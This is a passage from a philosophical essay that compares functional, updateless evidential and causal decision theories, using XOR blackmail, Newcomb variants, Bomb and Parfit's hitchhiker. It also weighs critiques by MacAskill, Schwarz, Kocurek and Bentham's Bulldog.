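where *E* is a possible course of events and M(*f*, *E*) is the weight the agent gives it on the supposition that it implements *f*. Having found the best mapping, it looks up the output for the input it has received. It could do the whole calculation before receiving anything.

The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives consistency over time as the motive for the theory. In its example, a stranger tosses a coin and asks for money if it lands tails. If it had landed heads, the stranger would have paid out, but only to someone willing to pay on tails. Followers of EDT and CDT refuse to pay once the coin has landed tails, although they would have agreed to beforehand.

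A UDT agent refuses to pay as long as M gives termites the same weight under both mappings. The formula doesn't specify how to calculate M. If the agent conditions on its mapping, UDT is updateless EDT. Soares and Fallenstein instead describe UDT as a combination of two separate ideas. The first is to choose policies. The second is to suppose that the algorithm's output changes as a matter of logic, which also changes everything else that computes the same algorithm. With both ideas, UDT is very close to FDT, especially the version that chooses whole policies, but the letter tests only the first idea.

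### Making a plan and keeping it

Refusing to pay because one would have wanted to commit to refusing beforehand sounds a lot like keeping a resolution. The philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have proposed theories on which a rational agent sticks to plans she has made. The recent post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that people would find theories like UDT easier to accept if they thought of them as "cooperating with your past self".

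A homeowner who follows EDT but keeps her resolutions does as well against the letter as a follower of FDT only if she resolved to refuse before it arrived. If she hears about the scheme beforehand, she makes that resolution, since she would pay up to $900 to be bound to refuse. But in the usual story, she first learns of the scheme from the letter. She has made no resolution, so she reasons as an ordinary evidentialist and pays. If she then thinks about the rumours the sender might exploit next, she resolves to refuse in future and keeps her money the second time.

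A cohesive or updateless agent also refuses to pay when the first letter arrives. Meacham stresses that cohesive decision theory requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, because the agent only needs to work out which strategy would have been best. She is cooperating with a past self who may never have thought about termites.

The planner does better in another case. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so under cohesive decision theory she should go, even though she expects to drink. A planner stays home, because she adopts only plans she expects to keep. The letter doesn't raise this problem, because keeping $1,000 takes no willpower.

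### A correlation with no function behind it

Updateless EDT and FDT agree about the letter because the homeowner's policy is not correlated with termites. They can disagree only when an agent's policy is evidence about the world even though nothing in the world computes or predicts the agent's decision function.

Suppose we change the termite story so that builders have treated the timber in half the town's houses against insects. Termites infest 5% of treated houses and 15% of untreated ones, so the average is still 10%. The treatment also gives off a faint vapour that makes people more willing to give money away, so 60% of people in treated houses would pay the sender, compared with 40% in untreated ones. The homeowner doesn't know which kind of house she has.

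Her policy is now evidence about the condition of her timber. Among people who would pay, 60% have treated houses and 9% have termites, compared with 40% and 11% among those who would refuse. With an infallible predictor, the expected losses are as follows.

| | Would pay | Would refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless EDT | $90,000 + $910 = $90,910 | $110,000 | Pay |
| FDT | $100,000 + $900 = $100,900 | $100,000 | Refuse |

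A functional agent treats the condition of her timber as fixed, because it doesn't depend on what her function returns. The updateless evidential agent pays because paying is good news about her timber. She pays even when the correlation is small, as long as the infestation rate is more than about 0.09 percentage points lower among payers than among non-payers.

It is harder to explain how she could come to hold these beliefs. If everyone in town followed updateless EDT and knew the figures, everyone would pay, whatever their timber, and the figures would be false. Yudkowsky and Soares raised the same objection to the smoking lesion problem in defence of EDT. The homeowner's figures can be accurate only if her neighbours decide in some other way, and the figures are relevant to her own case only if she doesn't realise that she decides differently.

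The vapour must also change her choice without changing anything she can detect, including what she wants. If it makes her feel generous, she can observe that feeling and choose a policy for what to do when she has it. That policy is not evidence about the timber, so she refuses.

The cosmic ray problem looks like a cleaner case, because there the agent's beliefs are accurate. Going updateless doesn't help her, since she observes nothing before choosing between the $1 and the $100. Conditioning on what her decision function returns, instead of on what her body does, does help. A ray affects her body but not the function, so learning that the function returned "take the $100" is no evidence of a ray, and she values that output at within a cent of $100. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such a theory, an evidential version of FDT, in a note. They don't adopt it because nobody has defined probabilities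 conditional on a function returning something it doesn't. FDT's own account of counterpossibles has a similar gap.

Such cases are therefore consistent, but only if the agent doesn't know either what causes her choices or how she differs from the people in her statistics. An evidentialist can fairly call this a defect in the agent's information. When she knows enough about herself, updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT in the blackmail letter case, Newcomb's problem, the transparent boxes and John's red light, without needing a theory of what depends on a mathematical function. The smoking lesion, the best-known case of disagreement, depends on the same kind of ignorance.

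The functionalist's best reply is that people seldom know exactly what motivates them, and a theory of choice ought to work for them too. If the whole town switched from refusing to paying, the same number of houses would have termites, whether or not their timber was treated. An agent who pays because of the 60% and the 40% is therefore managing the news, as Lewis complained, though by her choice of policy rather than of act. On this view, updateless EDT refuses the original letter for the wrong reason, because it refuses on the grounds that payers and refusers happen to have equally sound houses, while the functional agent refuses because paying does nothing about termites.

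That is a good reason to prefer FDT's explanation of the refusal, but it depends on the vapour, which isn't in the original story. In that story, an evidentialist who is willing to stop updating can also refuse to pay. But she then loses the most natural argument for EDT, that an agent should choose by the probabilities she actually has, because a homeowner who has just read the letter no longer thinks the chance of getting one is 10% or 90%.

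## Checking the objections to functional decision theory

An updateless evidentialist can refuse the letter using only ordinary conditional probabilities, but a follower of FDT has to ask what would happen if her decision function returned an output it does not return. Critics object that this question has no answer, that nobody can say what depends on a decision function, and that FDT makes people ignore what they can see.

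### Supposing the impossible

If the homeowner's function returns "refuse" when the letter comes, it does so necessarily. "The function returns 'pay'" is then false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". A conditional that starts from an impossibility like this is a *counterpossible*. FDT compares at least two outputs, but the function can return only one, so on this reading every decision requires considering a counterpossible.

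Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They don't know how to define the operation they want, which would revise an agent's probabilities on the supposition that some logical statement is true. Their formula instead takes as given a graph of what depends on each output. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. That comparison fits a homeowner who is still deliberating and doesn't know what her function returns, but it fits less well once she has worked out that she refuses and still wants to know what paying would have led to.

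Schwarz doubts that anyone has a good model of such suppositions. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows, including absurdities. If the homeowner reasoned this way, she would conclude that if her function returned "pay", her house would be both sound and infested, so she could not compare the outcomes of her options.

He also worries that her probabilities would be inconsistent. When she supposes that her function returns "pay", she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic. But arithmetic entails that the function returns "refuse", and under the standard rules of probability, anything that follows from a certainty is also certain. She would then have to give both outputs probability 1, although the probabilities of incompatible outputs can't add up to more than 1.

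This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares want to use a theorem by James Joyce that derives expected utility from more basic rules of preference and belief. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities. It also assumes that an agent who supposes an act supposes that she performs it. XOR blackmail violates the second assumption even if the first holds, because a homeowner who supposes that her function returns "refuse" expects to get a letter only 10% of the time, and without a letter she has nothing to refuse.

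In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) adds that the nearest world with different arithmetic might be nothing like ours. He argues that the laws of nature rely on mathematics, so a world where one sum came out differently might have no atoms and nothing of value. An agent would therefore learn nothing useful about termites by imagining such worlds.

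### Two ways out

The number on the homeowner's front door is 17, but it could have been even, because the builder might have numbered the street differently. The number 17 itself could not have been even. The phrase "the number on her door" refers to different numbers in different possible situations, whereas "17" always refers to the same one.

Kocurek (2024) makes the same distinction for decision functions in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Yudkowsky and Soares use "the agent's decision function" as a name for one fixed function, so it is impossible for that function to have a different output. But the phrase can also mean whatever function the agent happens to have. On that reading, the homeowner only has to suppose that she has a function that returns "pay", which is possible because many people have such a function and she could have been one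 of them.

The two readings coincide only under an assumption that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. An agent satisfies it if she is certain that she would still have the same function even if it recommended something else. Few people could be certain of that, because few know which function describes their deliberation. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who has learned her function from years of therapy or brain scans, or a theorist so convinced of one decision theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. An AI that can read its own source code is a more important exception, because FDT's inventors had such systems in mind.

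Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a similar idea, in which the agent imagines deciding by a different function. They object that the predictor studied her actual function, so the swap would not change the prediction. To change the prediction too, she must imagine that the predictor's model of her old function gave a different answer, which brings back the impossibility. This objection works if she imagines the swap happening after the prediction, but if she imagines having had a different function all along, the predictor would have studied that one.

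The letter case requires only the ordinary reading, on which the supposition is possible. If the homeowner had been someone who pays, the sender would have found this out, and her house would still have had a 10% chance of termites. Her expected losses are the same as before, so she refuses. As with updateless CDT, the timing of the imagined change makes no difference. The stock-trading AI in Soares and Fallenstein's original version may require the stricter reading, if it knows its own code and is certain that it would run that code whatever the code recommended.

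The ordinary reading, however, doesn't capture the dependence that Yudkowsky and Soares see between two calculators on opposite sides of the universe. On that reading, if a person had had a different decision function, a twin who had evolved independently on another planet would still have had the original one. Someone who wants her choice to count as settling the distant twin's needs the stricter reading.

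But the stricter reading also has a problem, which Schwarz illustrates with a case called Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children and be miserable. On the ordinary reading, he can suppose that his own function is different without supposing that his father's was, unless he thinks he inherited his function from his father.

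Kocurek's second reply is for agents who can't avoid the impossible supposition. Philosophers have several accounts of counterpossibles that FDT could adapt. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by similarity to the actual world. Others extend causal graphs to include mathematical facts. Kocurek favours a third kind, which treats such a supposition as a temporary change in what words mean. Someone who says "if whales were fish, they would be the largest fish" is using "fish" a little differently for that sentence, and listeners follow easily.

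The third account also answers Schwarz's worry about probability. When an agent reasons under an impossible supposition, her word "not" may stop following the usual rules, so that she accepts both a statement and what she calls its negation. A theorist describing her can still use "not" in the standard sense, and in the theorist's language the probability that she accepts a statement and the probability that she doesn't add up to 1. Schwarz's contradiction arises only if one mixes the agent's language with the theorist's.

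This shows that the probabilities can be coherent, but not which ones to use. The homeowner still needs to know why she may let arithmetic vary but must hold the termites fixed when she supposes "pay". Kocurek concedes that this problem remains, since which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on context. He is a causal decision theorist and argues only that the problem is solvable, not that FDT's verdicts are right. He suggests that artificial agents could learn by trial which ways of supposing earn them the most. But that method may go wrong in XOR blackmail, where LICDT, the causal agent that learned by experiment, came to pay because it counted only the occasions on which a letter had arrived.

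### Who draws the graph

On any of these accounts, someone has to specify what changes with the function's output and what doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding a method for working out subjunctive dependence may be the largest open problem for FDT. CDT's defenders can use statisticians' methods for working out causes from observation and experiment, although according to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), decision theorists tend to use causal diagrams as heuristic devices rather than as formal mathematical objects.

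In the June 2026 critique of FDT, Bentham's Bulldog concludes that the theory gives no recommendation in almost every case. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a predictor is unlikely to run exactly the agent's algorithm, and that there is no fact about how one algorithm would behave if a slightly different one did something impossible. Without such a fact, FDT couldn't tell anyone what to do even in Newcomb's problem.

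The letter is a good test of this because we can vary how the sender makes predictions and see whether the answer changes. As with the old questionnaire, being a payer costs the homeowner an extra $900 on average if the sender expects her to pay and $100 if not, so she loses money either way. The table compares four senders with predictors who use the same methods in Newcomb's problem. In the table, *a* is the chance that the sender expects her to pay, supposing that her function returns "pay".

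| How the predictor works | *a* | Extra cost of paying on the letter | FDT's choice in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models her reasoning perfectly | 100% | $900 | One box |
| Goes by eye colour, and hers suggests she pays | 100% | $900 | Both boxes |
| Goes by eye colour, and hers suggests she refuses | 0% | $100 | Both boxes |
| Uses a crude profile, which she thinks has a 60% chance of marking her as a payer | 60% | $580 | Both boxes |

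In the last three rows, the prediction doesn't depend on her function, and she still refuses. A critic who thinks there is no fact about whether a prediction depends on her function can leave *a* unspecified. FDT's advice about the letter holds without a value for *a*, but its advice about Newcomb's problem does not.

The crude profile is the most realistic of these. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues that a Newcomb experiment could be run with present technology if the predictor relied on statistical patterns in people's histories, such as age, school grades or birthplace. The predictions only have to be accurate enough for an evidential agent to take one box, which with the usual prizes means above 50.05%. Neal thinks taking both boxes is clearly right in these experiments. Almost perfect accuracy would require simulating the person's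 thoughts. She then couldn't tell whether she was the simulation, whose choice does cause the box to be full or empty, and in that case Neal recommends taking one box.

A follower of FDT can agree with both recommendations, but Neal derives them from CDT. The same reasoning extends to the letter. A causal agent who might be the sender's simulation has no reason to return "pay", because the only possible effect is that the real homeowner receives a demand when her house is sound. The agent therefore refuses whether she is the simulation or the real homeowner.

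MacAskill thinks that predictors like the crude one are a problem for FDT. For example, a predictor might know only where people come from, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Most ways of predicting someone's choice are more like this than like running their algorithm, so FDT will recommend two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. But people who favour one box rarely ask how the predictor works, and their intuition was supposed to be a reason to adopt FDT. Levinstein and Soares accept two-boxing when the predictor relies on eye colour. That is consistent, but it means that only some of the support for one-boxing is support for FDT.

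A recent defence, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), argues that one-boxing must be the answer once we assume that the agent and the predictor both depend on her decision procedure. This is a fair statement of what FDT implies, but it leaves open when the assumption holds, which is what MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog are asking.

### How similar two procedures must be

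MacAskill describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. The foreign calculator is computing the negative of each answer if its minus sign means what ours does, but it is doing the same calculation in different notation if foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers. MacAskill holds that there is no deeper fact about which algorithm a physical object runs, so there is no fact about whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm.

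A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay replied that philosophers of mind have worked on this question for a long time. The reader argued that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels, based on the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation. This is a reasonable answer to the calculator example, but the account only covers when two systems carry out the same computation. A predictor's computation is usually only roughly similar to the agent's, and the account doesn't specify how rough the match can be.

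Bentham's Bulldog argues that any measure of similarity between algorithms faces a dilemma. If two algorithms count as similar when their outputs are correlated, FDT turns into updateless EDT. If similarity is something else, FDT's defenders need to say what, and it can't depend on irrelevant matters such as whether two people make the same jokes.

The same critique illustrates the problem with two predictors that always agree. One checks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes. The other runs a simulation that is 99.9% accurate and is wrong about exactly the same people. FDT recommends taking both boxes against the first predictor and one box against the second. Bentham's Bulldog finds this absurd, and asks us to imagine that both predictors send their verdicts to the machine that fills the box, which acts on whichever arrives first. Since the verdicts are always the same,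 it surely can't matter which one that is.

A functionalist can reply that the two methods make the same predictions about people as they are, but would differ if someone had decided differently. Two lamps might come on together every evening, one because its owner presses a switch and the other because of a timer, but only the first would stay dark if she didn't press the switch. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it will not persuade a causalist, who thinks the agent's decision can't affect either prediction, just as pressing the switch can't affect the timer. There is nothing to dispute in the case of the letter, because FDT tells the homeowner to refuse whether the sender uses the gene or the simulation.

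MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change suddenly. If a physical process, such as a lesion, influences both people's choices and the contents of the box, and it gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a predictor, then at some point a tiny change must switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. This objection is serious if dependence is all or nothing. But Yudkowsky and Soares allow degrees of dependence, which makes the switch harmless. FDT recommends one box when that output would raise the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points, and at exactly that figure the two options are worth the same.

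The only judgement about dependence that matters for the letter is that the termites don't depend on the homeowner's function. That seems safe, but it is open to another of Schwarz's worries, which is whether we can suppose that her function gives a different output in one problem while holding fixed its outputs in all the others. Suppose a salesman offered to treat her timber last year for a modest fee. If imagining that she pays the sender means imagining someone who spends more freely in general, it may also mean imagining that she bought the treatment. Paying would then come out ahead if the treatment lowered the chance of termites by more than 0.09 percentage points.

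FDT's formula avoids this result by changing only the output for the input "letter" and leaving the output for "salesman" alone. This is sensible, since she could easily be someone who buys timber treatment and ignores strangers' letters. But whoever sets up the problem makes this choice, and the theory doesn't yet explain why it is the right one.

### Two full boxes

Even with a complete graph, critics would reject some of FDT's advice. In the *transparent Newcomb problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent sees that both boxes are full. The predictor filled box B only because it expected her to leave the $1,000 in box A. CDT and ordinary EDT recommend taking everything, while FDT, like updateless EDT, recommends leaving the $1,000.

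She notices the money, but when she considers taking both boxes, she imagines her function returning that output on seeing two full boxes, and then the predictor would probably have left box B empty. On the prior, leaving the $1,000 is therefore worth about $979,000 more than taking both.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by comparing it with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. An agent who follows CDT or EDT would see nothing to gain by paying once she was safe, so the driver usually leaves her to die. If death counts as losing $1,000,000, the average loss is about $11,000 for agents who would pay and about $990,000 for those who would not.

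The two problems have the same structure, since in each the agent gives up $1,000 after the good thing has happened. Many people nevertheless think that she should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to the framing. One story draws attention to the money in the box and the other to death in the desert, and a debt to someone who saved your life has moral weight.

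Their comparison shows that intuitions about such cases are unreliable, but either side can use it. A causalist may conclude that the hitchhiker should pay out of gratitude or honesty, but that an agent should take the money when nobody deserves either, as with the boxes.

### A visible bomb

The stakes are higher in MacAskill's case called Bomb, where FDT recommends taking the box that will kill you, Left. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. Her predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your example.

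MacAskill holds that this violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a principle he thinks any decision theory should satisfy. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. MacAskill thinks a version for near-certainty would do just as well, which would answer the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of such things.

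The functionalist reply starts from how rarely the bad case arises. Of a trillion trillion people who would take Left, about one burns, and all the others save $100. If burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a hundred-thousandth of a trillionth of a dollar. The policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. (FDT would recommend Right if you thought that burning was worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars, which some people might.)

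The researcher Abram Demski defended the use of the prior here in a comment on MacAskill's essay. The story's mention of the predictor's error rate implies that things could have gone differently. Demski argued that anyone who states a decision problem should also give a way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers do across everything that might happen when we try to put them into it. Followers of FDT do best on this test, although an individual follower may be very unlucky.

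MacAskill had anticipated this kind of reply and thought it proved too much. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. Choosing by the prior seems to mean eating avocado. Demski answered that the best policy on the prior is to eat whichever you turn out to like. This resolves the sandwich case, because nobody is predicting what you will eat, but it doesn't resolve the bomb case.

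Another commenter pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb in Left, it took Left, and the bomb in front of you must be due to a malfunction. In that case, what you do on seeing a bomb didn't affect the prediction, so under FDT you should also pay the $100. FDT conflicts with MacAskill's verdict only if the predictor simulated you looking at a bomb. MacAskill can stipulate that she did, so the commenter's point narrows his objection but doesn't remove it.

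Bentham's Bulldog replies that the rarity of the case is irrelevant to someone who is in it. You can see the bomb, and you know that taking Left will bring you no benefit. In another case from the critique, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes only those who, according to a 99.9% accurate simulation, would painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no further benefit. Under FDT, people who have woken should cut off the leg when the time comes. The reply from rarity doesn't apply here, because almost every follower of FDT would wake up and then do it.

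A defender can only say that the agent gives up her leg in exchange for having woken, just as the hitchhiker pays $1,000 for the ride to the city. That position is consistent, and someone who would pay the driver has some reason to take it seriously. But it requires the agent to give up her leg after she has already woken, when nobody can take that back. Anyone who rejects such sacrifices will reject FDT, however well its followers do on average.

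### What the homeowner gives up

A homeowner who refuses to pay also seems to ignore an observation. If the sender is 99% accurate and her function returns "refuse", her chance of having termites after receiving the letter is 91.7%, yet she compares her options using the prior of 10%. The table compares her case with the other two.

| | What she observes | What FDT recommends | What this costs her, given what she observes | What the policy gains on average |
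|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | Two full boxes | Leave the $1,000 | $1,000 | About $979,000 |
| Bomb | A bomb in Left | Take Left | Her life, less $100 | Almost $100 |
| Letter | Probable termites | Keep the $1,000 | Nothing | About $900 |

Using the prior probability of termites doesn't make the homeowner worse off, because keeping her money is better whatever that probability is. Even if an exterminator told her for certain whether the house was infested, she should still refuse to pay under Guaranteed Payoffs. MacAskill's objection to FDT therefore doesn't count against refusing the letter's demand.

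MacAskill suggests that we can keep much of what attracts people to FDT without accepting it. On the view he calls global causal decision theory, we judge acts and dispositions separately, each by their own effects. So in Bomb, taking Right is the right act, even if it would have been better to be someone disposed to take Left. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which defends verdicts like FDT's, traces much of the disagreement to different ideas of what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean. This disagreement doesn't affect what to do in XOR blackmail, because refusing is both the better act and the better disposition.
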